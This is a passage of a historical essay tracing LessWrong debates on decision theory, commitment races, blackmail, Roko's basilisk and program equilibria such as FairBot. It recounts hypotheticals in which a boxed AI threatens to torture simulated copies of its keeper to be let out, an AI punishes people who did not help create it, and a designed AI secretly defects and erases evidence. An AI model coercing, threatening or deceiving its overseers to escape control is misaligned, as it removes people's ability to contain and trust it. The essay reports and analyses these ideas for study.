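| A waits | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| A locks in $9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

The payoffs are structured like those in Chicken. If r is the chance that B has already locked in its demand, A can expect 9(1 − r) dollars from locking in and 5(1 − r) + r from waiting, so locking in is better when r is below 0.8. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each AI locks in 80 per cent of the time. Both therefore lock in and get nothing in 64 per cent of encounters, and each averages $1.80, compared with $5 from an even split.

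Another contributor replied that Dai's argument assumes the second AI follows CDT. This contributor wrote that two selfish CDT agents that can both precommit "will generally wind up sabotaging each other". Together, Dai's argument and the reply describe a commitment race between AIs. But the contributor presented the sabotage as a reason to reject CDT, which suggests that a better decision theory would prevent it.

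Yudkowsky pointed out that Dai's conclusion fails if the first AI already knows that most AIs will "suicidally" refuse an unfair agreement. In the $10 split, suppose a fraction k of AIs refuse any demand above $5. Locking in a demand for $9 is then worth $9(1 − k) on average, which is better than an even split only if k is below 4/9. But a policy of refusing unfair offers is itself a commitment, and it deters only an AI that learns of it before locking in a demand. When a refuser meets an AI that has already committed to demanding $9, both get nothing, and the refuser gives up the $1 it could have had.

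### Nesov's proposal to decide before looking

Dai asked what should replace CDT, and said he would keep using CDT until Yudkowsky published his theory. Nesov suggested an "upgrade" that would work with any decision theory that has this weakness. Before making a decision, the agent sets aside everything it has observed except what it needs to frame the decision. If it has observed X, it first chooses a rule of the form "if X, do A; otherwise, do B", and only then recalls whether X is true. An agent that has lost a bet will therefore have decided to pay before it remembers losing.

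Nesov did not apply this to bargaining between AIs. In the $10 split, X could be the observation that the other side has committed to demanding $9. An AI that decides this way might refuse to give in, for the same reason as the updateless driver in Chicken.

Dai objected that an agent gains by making others believe that it uses such a theory, whether or not it does, so he saw no reason to believe the claim without proof. Nesov answered that an agent would precommit only when it knew this would help. In a bargain, precommitting helps only if the other side can tell whether the agent has done so, which is different from being able to tell which decision theory it uses. He added that an agent known to be able to precommit is harder to predict, because it has more options.

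Dai accepted that Nesov's approach gives better results in dealings with Omega, with copies of oneself and with a counterpart in another possible world. He then asked whether it helps two AIs that do not start out thinking they are copies of each other. He requested a specific scenario with a worked solution, but nobody supplied one. Commitment races arise between agents like these, so Dai had raised the hardest case for the updateless idea before he built a theory on it.

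In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that August, Dai wrote that he thought he had got the idea of not updating from Nesov, and linked to Nesov's comment in the Schelling thread. This is good evidence of where the idea came from, since Dai was writing within weeks of the exchange and credited someone else. Nesov's comment was a reply to Dai's question about what should replace CDT, which arose from the argument about AIs that commit first. UDT therefore grew partly out of a discussion of the commitment problem, although its first published test case was counterfactual mugging, in which only one agent has a decision to make.

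### Unilateral and consensual proof

Dai also considered whether the AIs could avoid the problem by limiting how they prove their source code to each other. He imagined two trustworthy devices. With the first, the AI that wants to prove its code types in a string, and the device sends it to the other AI with a 1 if it is the prover's real source code and a 0 if not. Dai called this unilateral proof, because the other AI receives the message whether it wants to or not. With the second device, which provides consensual proof, both AIs type in a string, and each receives a 1 only if the two strings match and are the prover's real source code. Dai concluded that Slepnev's result requires consensual proof to be possible and unilateral proof to be impossible.

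In the $10 split, B could use the second device to check only for a program that offers an even split. If A has rewritten itself to demand $9, the device returns a 0. B then knows that A is not running the fair program, but has no proof that A cannot back down, so B has no reason to settle for $1. A can foresee this and gains nothing by locking in its demand.

Consensual proof protects B much as a broken radio protected Schelling's bargainer, by keeping out news of a commitment. It would be less useful to an AI that can predict or simulate its opponent, because the AI could discover the commitment without any device. To stay safe, such an AI would have to avoid thinking about its opponent too closely.

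Slepnev thought that consensual proof was not enough either. In his view, the players need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's code, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. Otherwise, an AI could arrange to be "out of town" when the message arrived that would oblige it to cooperate. It would then treat the other AI as a defector, while the other trusted it. ("Defect" is the usual term for refusing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

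Dai answered with a protocol in which the two programs take turns sending a 1 or a 0 over a secure channel. The number of 1s a program has sent may exceed the number it has received by at most one. Each program treats the other as a cooperator only if it receives N of the 1s before a deadline. Either player can cut the channel, but neither can read it. To cheat, a player would have to cut the channel just after the other program had received enough 1s and before its own had. As N grows, the chance of guessing that moment approaches zero. The protocol handles faulty communication between programs willing to be fair, but it does not stop an AI from announcing an unfair demand when unilateral proof is possible.

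### An ultimatum about nuclear weapons

In a longer argument in the same thread, Dai defended the idea that the United States could have announced after the Second World War that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to develop them. A reader asked whether he would really have bombed London. Dai said he would have tried secret diplomacy first, then threatened to destroy one British site a day until Britain ended its nuclear programme. He thought backward induction (working out the last move of a game and reasoning back from it) should have convinced Britain never to start.

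One critic compared the plan to the ultimatum game. If a single ally refused, the United States would have to abandon its policy or commit mass murder. Richard Kennaway objected that such games are easy to win in your imagination, because the imagined opponent always makes the rational move, while a real opponent "goes and does something else".

One defender of the ultimatum was willing to accept a high risk of failure. He supposed that mutual deterrence had a 10 per cent chance of ending with the world destroyed. The ultimatum would reduce this to 5 per cent but carry a 50 per cent chance of losing a city. On those figures, the ultimatum is better if destroying the world is more than ten times as bad as destroying a city. The numbers were invented, but they show how someone can knowingly commit first despite a 50 per cent chance of a clash.

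### Yudkowsky's unsolved bargaining problems

Yudkowsky had already encountered bargaining through other problems. Besides counterfactual mugging, his July list contains two problems about groups of agents that choose in response to each other. He published the list after a participant in a summer project at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, asked for a research problem. He wrote that this was the only one he could think of that he could hand to someone else.

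The economist Robin Hanson had given him the first of the two. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each and leave the other four with nothing. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six members of the new majority get more than before. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who now have nothing and divide the pie into sixths again. For every majority, there is another whose members would all get more.

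A commenter pointed out that economists already had a term for the problem in Hanson's game, an "empty core", which means that whatever the division, some group can do better by breaking away. Another commenter reduced the problem to three people. If A and B split the pie equally, C can offer B 55 per cent and keep 45. A can then offer C 50 per cent, leaving B with nothing, and the bidding can go on forever. A third suggested penalizing delay, as in a standard economic model where two people take turns making offers. The result then depends on how impatient each person is.

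Binding commitments would also end the bidding. The first six agents to sign an unbreakable agreement could each keep a sixth of the pie, so every agent would want to be among the first to sign. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion. He wanted to know what ideal agents would do and treated the endless cycle as a gap in the theory.

His other problem was a regress. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a TDT agent wants to cooperate only if the other agent's cooperation depends on its own, so expecting the other to cooperate isn't enough. But the other agent has the same aim, so each one's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, and so on. Two agents in the same position can stop the regress by expecting to reach the same conclusion.

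Yudkowsky had no general solution for agents in different positions. He wrote that TDT worked only when other agents' decisions could be treated as "functions of one argument", that argument being the choice of the agent using TDT. This holds for the predictor in Newcomb's problem and the driver who picks up Parfit's hitchhiker. It does not hold for two AIs bargaining over $10, because each could make its demand depend on how the other would respond.

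One reader thought that programs able to recognise copies of themselves could already avoid the regress. The reader thought the asymmetric case was hard only because fair division is, and that the same method would work there if everyone accepted one procedure as fair. This narrowed the problem considerably but left open how agents would come to accept the same procedure when each preferred a different one.

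A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his summary of TDT, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems, counterfactual mugging, but that the others remained. The bargaining problems were therefore still unsolved.

### AIs built to defect

The longest dispute under Dai's August post began with a hypothetical contest in which Omega asks two skilled people to design an AI each. The AIs face some problems alone, including Newcomb's, and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives his AI's total score. Dai thought the designers would want their AIs to defect in the last game, since neither designer's choice affects the other's. But if both AIs follow TDT, and know that they both do, they will cooperate, so the designers would have to add an exception to the theory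 to make them defect.

Yudkowsky replied that no exception was necessary, because a TDT agent already defects against an opponent whose choice is unrelated to its own. He also denied that the designers' choices were independent. Dai expected every designer to reach the same conclusion he had, and Yudkowsky thought this already amounted to believing that their reasoning was correlated.

Dai then imagined a designer with a brain lesion that makes him defect without knowing it. If everyone else builds AIs that cooperate, his AI beats them all. In a later version the designer does it on purpose. He pretends to agree with Yudkowsky, builds an AI that follows TDT except in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and has the AI alter his memory to leave no evidence. Dai asked why he shouldn't do this himself and win.

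Under the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each man was partly right. Suppose a fraction d of AIs are disguised defectors and the rest follow TDT. The TDT agents average 5(1 − d) if they cooperate and get 1 each if they all defect, so cooperating is better for them when d is below 0.8. But a disguised defector averages 6(1 − d) + d, which is always 1 more than a cooperating TDT agent averages. Yudkowsky accepted that a rare and unpredictable defector could profit. If enough designers built such defectors, though, TDT agents would expect them and defect against everyone they could not identify, and the advantage would disappear.

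Yudkowsky and Dai also disagreed about whether other agents would convert to TDT. According to Yudkowsky, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7am will use TDT only towards those who look at its source code after 7am, because the change can't affect what others have already seen. Dai argued that if AIs can't prove what code they run, a CDT agent has no reason to adopt a theory that might lead it to cooperate, because converting would not change what its opponents do. Yudkowsky replied that this argument takes the other player's choice as fixed, just as two-boxers take the contents of Newcomb's boxes as fixed.

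The disguised defector gains from a commitment that nobody else knows about, whereas an AI that locks in a demand for $9 gains only if the other side knows. Dai's example is therefore free-riding rather than a race to commit, and it is weaker evidence than his July comment that contributors had seen the later problem. It does show that he and Yudkowsky saw choosing an AI's decision theory as a kind of commitment, which the designer makes before knowing what other designers have done.

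### The "first-mover problem in TDT"

Nesov doubted that two TDT agents would always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if each knew that the other followed TDT, because agents can randomise. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without harming the other. Besides full cooperation, the efficient outcomes are those where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only some of the time.

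The Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem much like the $10 split. With the same payoffs as before, suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability q. A averages 5q and B averages 6 − q. At q = 1/4, B gets 5.75 and A gets 1.25, which is still more than the 1 each would get if both refused. B could therefore say that it will cooperate a quarter of the time if A always cooperates, and never otherwise. A could make the same demand of B, and if neither gives way, both get 1.

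Nesov had no solution to this bargaining problem, which he also called the "fairness problem" and the "first-mover problem in TDT". He explained none of the three names, which suggests he expected other contributors to recognise them. The last name matters most for the history because it places a problem about moving first within TDT, the theory meant to replace CDT. In July, a contributor had blamed the mutual sabotage of AIs on CDT.

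Another participant challenged Yudkowsky with the same difficulty. Yudkowsky had just claimed that a TDT agent would defect whenever its designer should want it to, while admitting that his July problems were an exception. In the participant's example, two agents play a single game in which their positions differ. One cares about human lives and the other about paperclips, so neither can compensate the other in a common currency. Both know they run identical versions of TDT. The participant asked how to calculate which outcome they would reach, but nobody in the August thread answered.

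### "Smart Losers"

Yudkowsky also told Dai to retract an older essay, "Smart Losers", which described how intelligence can be a disadvantage. In the essay's scenario, many players meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. They get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 10. Half of the results are public, so players can cooperate with those who have a good record and punish those who do not. The other half, apparently chosen at random, stay secret.

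Some "smart" players can predict which results will stay secret, and everyone knows who they are. A smart player gains by defecting in the secret rounds, so an ordinary player who meets a smart one expects a defection half the time. For the ordinary player, cooperating in that round is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Depending on how much the players value future rounds, the ordinary players may do best to treat all the smart ones as cheats from the start, in which case the smart players do worse than the ordinary ones.

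Yudkowsky objected that "smart agents win". He thought Dai had assumed that smart players consider only the direct effects of defecting in a secret round. If ordinary players can work out what a smart player will decide, he argued, the smart player should recognize that their distrust results from its own decision procedure. It should therefore cooperate even in secret, and they will trust it. Dai replied that he had been writing about the evolution of intelligence. Ancestral humans could not simulate cleverer rivals, so a rival's decision could not affect whether they trusted it, and a mutant that defected in secret would have had an advantage over honest smart players.

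The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky's applies when the less able players can predict the more able ones, and Dai's applies when they can only observe a few results. As another reader pointed out, players in Dai's game are hurt by being known to be smart, not by being smart. The game contains no race, but it contradicts the usual assumption that an agent benefits from being able to work out more. The man with the broken radio had also gained from knowing less. By the end of the summer, LessWrong contributors had two models in which better information weakens a player's position, though nobody had combined them with Dai's argument about AIs that commit first.

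### What had been said by the end of 2009

LessWrong contributors had described the basic structure of a commitment race by August 2009. Dai explained why an AI should commit to an unfair demand before its opponent does, and another contributor explained why two AIs that both did this would harm each other. Yudkowsky suggested refusing unfair demands to deter them. Nesov linked the advantage of moving first to TDT.

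No one in these discussions addressed what happens when both AIs are updateless, or argued that an agent might gain by committing before it has had time to think. For Dai, being first meant completing a proof before the other side did. That assumes an order in time, which two agents that predict each other need not have. A remark by Kennaway in the Schelling thread comes much closer to the commitment-race problem. He called it problematic to ask who precommits "first" when rational actors have plenty of time to model each other's strategies in advance. One side could resolve to ignore threats, and the other could resolve to ignore that resolution.

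Kennaway's remark almost certainly dates from after July 2009, so it is weak evidence that anyone anticipated the later debate that early. In the same exchange he mentions UDT, which Dai had not yet published in July, and alludes to a "Forbidden Topic", apparently an argument about blackmail that Yudkowsky banned from the forum in 2010. LessWrong threads stay open for years, and both of these contain much later comments. One comment on the Schelling post reports what several AI systems said about Bertrand Russell's views, and one on Dai's post includes code that runs only on versions of Python released since December 2016.

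The year of a post is therefore a poor guide to the date of a comment beneath it. Stored copies that leave out names and times make comments even harder to date, although the date can sometimes be inferred from the conversation. Dai's comment that he was waiting for Yudkowsky to publish, for example, must have been written before 19 August 2009. People could also edit their comments later, and Dai marked several additions to his own.

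Even a securely dated comment shows only that someone had an idea by then, and others may have had it earlier. More than fifty years before Dai described his AIs, Schelling had described two bargainers who commit by letter at the same moment. Nesov may not have been the first to find the updateless rule, either. One contributor to the August thread claimed to have found a similar rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted his, but they had not written it up properly. Dai gave Nesov the credit but remembered posting something similar to the everything-list in 2001.

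Showing that an early comment influenced later work is even harder. Dai's link to Nesov's comment shows that the comment influenced UDT. These threads contain no comparable evidence that the first-mover argument led to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay on commitment races, even though he later corrected his date for the idea to 2009.

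## Blackmail as a test case, 2010 to 2013

From 2010, LessWrong contributors studied threats mainly through stories about blackmail. An updateless agent that can keep an unenforced promise can also carry out a threat even when doing so harms it. It might also be an easy victim, since it takes account of what other agents would do in situations that never arise. This made blackmail a natural test of whether others could exploit such an agent. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly lists blackmail among the standard cases in which being irrational seems to be an advantage.

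Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote several of the main posts. In "The AI in a box boxes you", from February 2010, an AI confined to a computer asks its keeper to let it out. The AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of the keeper, all in the keeper's present situation, and to torture those that refuse. The keeper can't tell whether they are the original or a copy. With a million copies, the chance of being the original is about one in a million.

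A keeper who cares only about their own safety will probably give in. An updateless keeper chooses one policy for the original and all the copies. If the AI can predict that the policy is to refuse, it gains nothing from the threat and would use up computing power running the copies. But if the AI would torture the copies anyway, refusing is disastrous.

### The countess and the baron

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, posted by 10 March 2010, describes a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop at the Singularity Institute. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. The payment is worth 10, and each of them loses 100 if he reveals the affair. The table gives the baron's payoff, then the countess's.

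| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

The baron acts after the countess, so his tactic can depend on what she does. He has four tactics and assumes she will work out which one he is using. If he will keep silent whatever she does, or reveal the affair only if she pays, she won't pay and both get 0. If he will reveal it whatever she does, she won't pay and both get −100. If he will reveal it only if she refuses to pay, she pays and he gets 10. He therefore chooses blackmail. He doesn't expect to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much that would hurt him. Armstrong remarked that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace too.

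Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron considers how the countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she treats his tactic as fixed. Armstrong pointed out that Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem. An agent that treats the other side's policy as fixed and makes the best of it gets $1,000,000 from Omega, but the countess loses 10 by doing the same.

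Two agents cannot each have this advantage over the other, but a third party could have it over the baron. In Armstrong's example, the countess's brother promises to shoot the baron if he blackmails her.

### Refusing to pay, and the counter-move

One reader asked what would stop the countess from committing never to pay. If the baron can predict that she won't pay, blackmail is worth −100 to him and silence is worth 0, so he keeps silent and she gets 0 instead of −10. An updateless countess would not need to commit in advance. In the comments, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the countess could decide not to pay, whatever the baron did, and that the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another commenter recalled that Parfit had favoured ignoring threats in a world where people cannot hide their dispositions.

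The countess's refusal deters the baron only if he lets her policy influence his. He can instead decide to make the threat and carry it out no matter how he predicts she will respond. The next table compares their policies using Armstrong's payoffs.

| | Countess pays when threatened | Countess never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens only if he predicts payment | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Baron always threatens and follows through | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

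If the baron always threatens, the countess does better by paying. If she never pays, he does better by threatening only those who would pay. As in Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes when neither does.

Each side's best policy depends on whom it expects to meet. Suppose a fraction e of barons always threaten, and the rest threaten only a countess who would pay. A countess who never pays averages −100e, and one who pays gets −10, so refusing is better when e is below 10 per cent. Now suppose a fraction r of countesses never pay, and the rest pay only a baron who would threaten them regardless. A baron who always threatens averages 10(1 − r) − 100r, and one who backs down gets 0, so always threatening is better when r is below 1/11 (about 9 per cent). If both sides expect few stubborn opponents, both have a reason to be stubborn, and if both are, both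 get −100.

UDT1.1 does not settle whose policy comes first. The value of each agent's policy depends on how the other's policy would change in response, and Dai had left working out that change to an unexplained "mathematical intuition". The countess will refuse if her intuition treats the baron's policy as depending on hers, and the baron will threaten if his intuition treats her policy as depending on his.

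One of Armstrong's readers wrote that "who precommits first wins", because a countess who commits after the baron does can no longer deter him. Another replied that there is no "first", since an agent's source code already determines what it will do. On this view, an agent can reveal its commitments but not make them. This removes timing from the problem but leaves open which of two incompatible programs an agent should have.

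A third commenter proposed paying only blackmailers who would threaten even a victim certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them this stubborn. This removes the incentive to become stubborn for profit, but the victim has to know how the blackmailer became stubborn.

One comment on the post contains a phrase very close to the problem's later name. Its writer imagined the countess committing to reveal everything herself if the baron blackmailed her, and the baron committing to blackmail her no matter what. The two would be in a "precommitment race" until one gave way or "they both make each other miserable". The comment has no reliable date, but its writer apologised for replying late because of illness, which suggests a delay of weeks or months, not years.

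### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that responds to offers but not to threats must be able to tell them apart, and it cannot do so from the payoffs alone. When the baron threatens her, the countess must choose between losing 10 and losing 100. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same choice, since he can buy a ride for 10 and would lose 100 without it. An updateless agent would want to refuse the baron and pay the driver. The difference is that the countess would have lost nothing if the baron had never approached her, while the hitchhiker would have lost 100 if the driver had never stopped.

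In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (December 2010), Nesov examined a definition based on this difference. A blackmailer presents the victim with two options that are both worse than the "default", one of which benefits the blackmailer. In ordinary trade, the default is worse than what is on offer. Nesov questioned why the default should affect the decision, since it is no longer possible once someone has made the threat. He suspected that people call a situation blackmail when their intuition has already told them not to cooperate. If so, they have already done the hardest step, deciding whether to cooperate, before they apply the rule "Don't respond to blackmail".

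His readers found cases in which the default is disputed. A bystander who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child seems to be offering a trade, because the child would drown if the bystander did nothing. Most people would call the demand extortion, because they think the bystander ought to save the child without being paid. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of blackmail.

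One reader suggested telling threats from offers by asking what the other party would do if it thought the agent didn't respond to incentives. The baron would keep silent, so his demand is a threat. But someone who had altered himself to enjoy revealing affairs would reveal this one anyway, so the test would mistake his threat for an offer. Another reader proposed a test that fits updateless reasoning better. A demand is extortion if the target would be better off being known to refuse such demands, and trade if the target would be better off being known to accept them. This test helps against a baron who adjusts to the countess's policy, but not against one who always threatens, because being known to refuse then leaves the countess worse off.

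Armstrong returned to the question in July 2013 with a comic story about the same two characters. The baron arranges for an assistant to publish their love letters unless the countess gives him a vase. This is plainly blackmail because publication would hurt the baron too, he arranges it only to force her to act, and she would prefer that he couldn't arrange it. The baron then considers buying a sandal that she needs so that he can sell it to her at a higher price. This meets the same three conditions, since he has no other use for the sandal and she would rather buy it herself, but many people would call it ordinary commerce. His public commitment to accept no less than 20 pieces of silver for a sandal that cost him 19.98 also meets all three conditions.

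Armstrong asked for more borderline cases in *Semi open thread blackmail*, also from July 2013. He began with a contract to make a car for £100 that doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The buyer left the colour out because the maker would lose money by using green, but the omission lets the maker threaten to use green unless the buyer pays extra. The contract permits either colour, so the parties could disagree about whether black was the default.

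*Blackmail / Extortion*, by Ravid and Raemon, defines blackmail as a threat to reveal information, and extortion as the more general practice of threatening someone to get something. LessWrong contributors usually called both "blackmail", which added to the confusion. Later writers did not agree on a boundary between extortion, trade and legitimate threats, such as criminal prosecution. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, lists this blurred line among the complications of real cases.

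### Roko's post and the ban

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied the idea of blackmail to a future AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Roko argued that such an AI would want to have existed sooner. His main claim, quoted in the forum's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, was that the AI might therefore punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. If people could foresee this, they would have a reason to give more. The threat would apply mainly to those who had thought about the argument, because they could better predict the AI's behaviour.

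Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, though many later accounts present his post as an appeal for donations to build one.

Yudkowsky replied angrily in a comment. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of the episode as a form of implicit religion, dates the comment to 24 July. He wrote that people should accept beneficial trades with distant agents and ignore their blackmail, although he admitted that nobody could yet prove this formally. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from the forum.

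The ban drew attention to the argument. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, became the main source of information about the argument, and other sites repeated the claim that the forum's users believed it. According to LessWrong's account, most users had rejected it from the start. Yudkowsky discussed the argument on Reddit in August 2014 and commented in a LessWrong thread about a related cartoon that November, which suggests that the forum was no longer strictly enforcing the ban. The ban had formally ended by October 2015.

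Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko was right, but was shocked that someone who believed they had found a dangerous idea would publish it. He said he deleted the post because some variant of the idea might prove harmful and he saw no benefit in spreading any version of it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* also quotes him as calling the removal "a huge mistake".

The simplest objection to Roko's argument is that punishing people after the AI exists cannot cause it to have existed sooner. This objection is decisive under CDT, but not under TDT or UDT. Yudkowsky therefore put more weight on what a human would have to know. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never used resources to carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if a person understood its reasoning well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth,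 including himself, did.

He also argued that an AI with humane values would not torture people, and that if he expected a design to torture people, he would build a different AI. Finally, a person can refuse to give in, which removes the motive for the threat. This last argument is the same as the countess's refusal and has the same weakness against a blackmailer who threatens regardless. The argument from ignorance doesn't depend on solving that problem, so it is the stronger reason to think Roko's scenario fails.

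RationalWiki quotes Yudkowsky as saying that under his kind of decision theory, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". But according to LessWrong's account, nobody had formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail, or shown whether agents using TDT or UDT would give in.

### Whether the ban slowed work on threats

The ban removed some relevant discussion. Nesov wrote that his earlier remarks on the concept of blackmail had disappeared with the rest, although they were not quite on the forbidden topic. When he posted about the concept that December, he asked readers not to mention powerful AIs. Another user complained that the ban also prevented people from explaining why Roko was wrong. In 2014, Yudkowsky said that he was still leaving out further objections to Roko's argument in case someone found a way around those he had given.

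Moderation also drew threats. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, users discussed someone who had responded to a deletion by claiming to raise the risk of human extinction. One calculated that this, if true, would amount to killing about 6,790 people on average. Another called it an attempt to blackmail the moderators.

But some of the work on threats was already private before the ban. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation*, apparently writing soon after the workshop, had heard of rough drafts circulating at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute but couldn't get copies. Timelines Wiki records a private mailing list on decision theory that was active by April 2010. Dai proposed a further version of his theory there in 2011, but no public description appeared until September 2013. These delays may have had nothing to do with Roko.

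The claim that the ban slowed the field is conjecture, because no one appears to have measured how much public work on threats there would have been without it. Timelines Wiki labels 2012 "stagnation?" in its history of decision theory but gives no cause. It also describes 2010 to 2012 as "more progress", which fits poorly with the idea that a ban in July 2010 stopped work on decision theory as a whole.

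## Proofs and tournaments with programs that read each other's code

Whether the countess can safely refuse to pay depends on how the baron's policy responds to hers, which the blackmail stories don't specify. An open-source game makes this explicit. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code and then chooses a move, so anyone who can follow the code can work out how one player's move depends on another's. Researchers have used such games to prove that self-interested programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

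### Cooperation between exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz began with John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He considered a program that compares its own text with that of the other player's program, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 5 each. If one switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

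*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with the same program. The paper calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. Two CliqueBots that differ in a single variable name will defect against each other, so a world with several versions of CliqueBot would contain several cliques, each defecting against the rest.

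Tennenholtz also proved the much more general result that any outcome the players can reach is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their security value. A player's security value is the payoff they can guarantee themselves even if everyone else tries to minimize it, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To sustain such an outcome, the players all submit the same program, which contains a part for each of them. If all the texts match, each player plays their part. If one player submits something else, the others hold that player down to their security value.

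In Nesov's lopsided outcome, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates a quarter of the time. This is an equilibrium because both players get more than 1. Swapping the players' roles gives another equilibrium, and full cooperation is also an equilibrium.

### Freaky Fairness

Slepnev (2009), in *Freaky Fairness*, tried to specify which outcome the programs should choose. His program works in three steps:

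1. It calculates the security value of every possible group of players, meaning the total that the group can guarantee itself.
2. It sorts the other players into friends, whose programs are exact copies of it, and enemies.
3. If there are no enemies, it plays its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff and then makes payments so that everyone receives their Shapley value. If there are any enemies, it helps to hold them down to their group's security value.

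The Shapley value is a standard way of dividing a joint gain. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. With two players, each receives their security value plus half of what remains of the total after subtracting both security values. In the $10 split described earlier, each AI has a security value of $0 because the other can demand the whole sum, so each would receive $5.

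Slepnev noticed that the division could depend on who moves first. In his example, two players share $6. One of them is entitled to slightly less than $3 if entitlements are based on what each player can guarantee by choosing first, and slightly more than $3 if they are based on what each can guarantee by choosing second. The two measures agree when players can randomise.

The method requires payoffs that players can transfer to one another, such as money. Slepnev expected games without transfers to have several efficient equilibria, with no clear way to tell which was better. The method also requires all players to have chosen the Shapley value as their standard of fairness and written it into identical code. Dai pointed out in July 2009 that it can fail if one program can prove its code to another that would do better not knowing it.

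The LessWrong user benelliott found a further error in January 2011. Slepnev had claimed that no group could gain by deviating from his program. In benelliott's counterexample, *Freaky unfairness*, three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. Slepnev's program would give each player $100, but two players who abandon it together can both nominate one of themselves and take $150 each, and the third cannot stop them. Slepnev's claim holds only if some division gives every group at least its security value. No division does so here, for the same reason that Hanson's voters could never settle on a division of their pie. A single player still can't gain by deviating, so the program remains an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, though participants in the discussion called it "one of infinitely many".

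### Löb's theorem and cooperation without copies

Slepnev also found a way to end Yudkowsky's regress, in which each agent will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. His method does not require the two programs to be identical. He proved the result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission.

The program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about what programs do. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

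It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if it can prove some statement, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The assumption looks too weak to guarantee a proof, since it covers only what would follow if one existed.

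Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
3. It follows that if A and B are both provable, both are true.
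4. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 4. Under Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate.

Mutual defection had seemed equally consistent, with each program defecting because it found no proof. The proof rules this out because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect will defect against each other, although they may sound more trusting than FairBot. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the six steps shows this.

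A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to some maximum length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough. LessWrong readers had discussed a version of Slepnev's argument with limited proofs in an earlier thread, *AI cooperation in practice*, where one of them looked for a way to coordinate without the "huge computational expense". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised programs with limited proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

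FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. It can cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language, and even with one that uses somewhat different axioms.

### PrudentBot and the search for a best program

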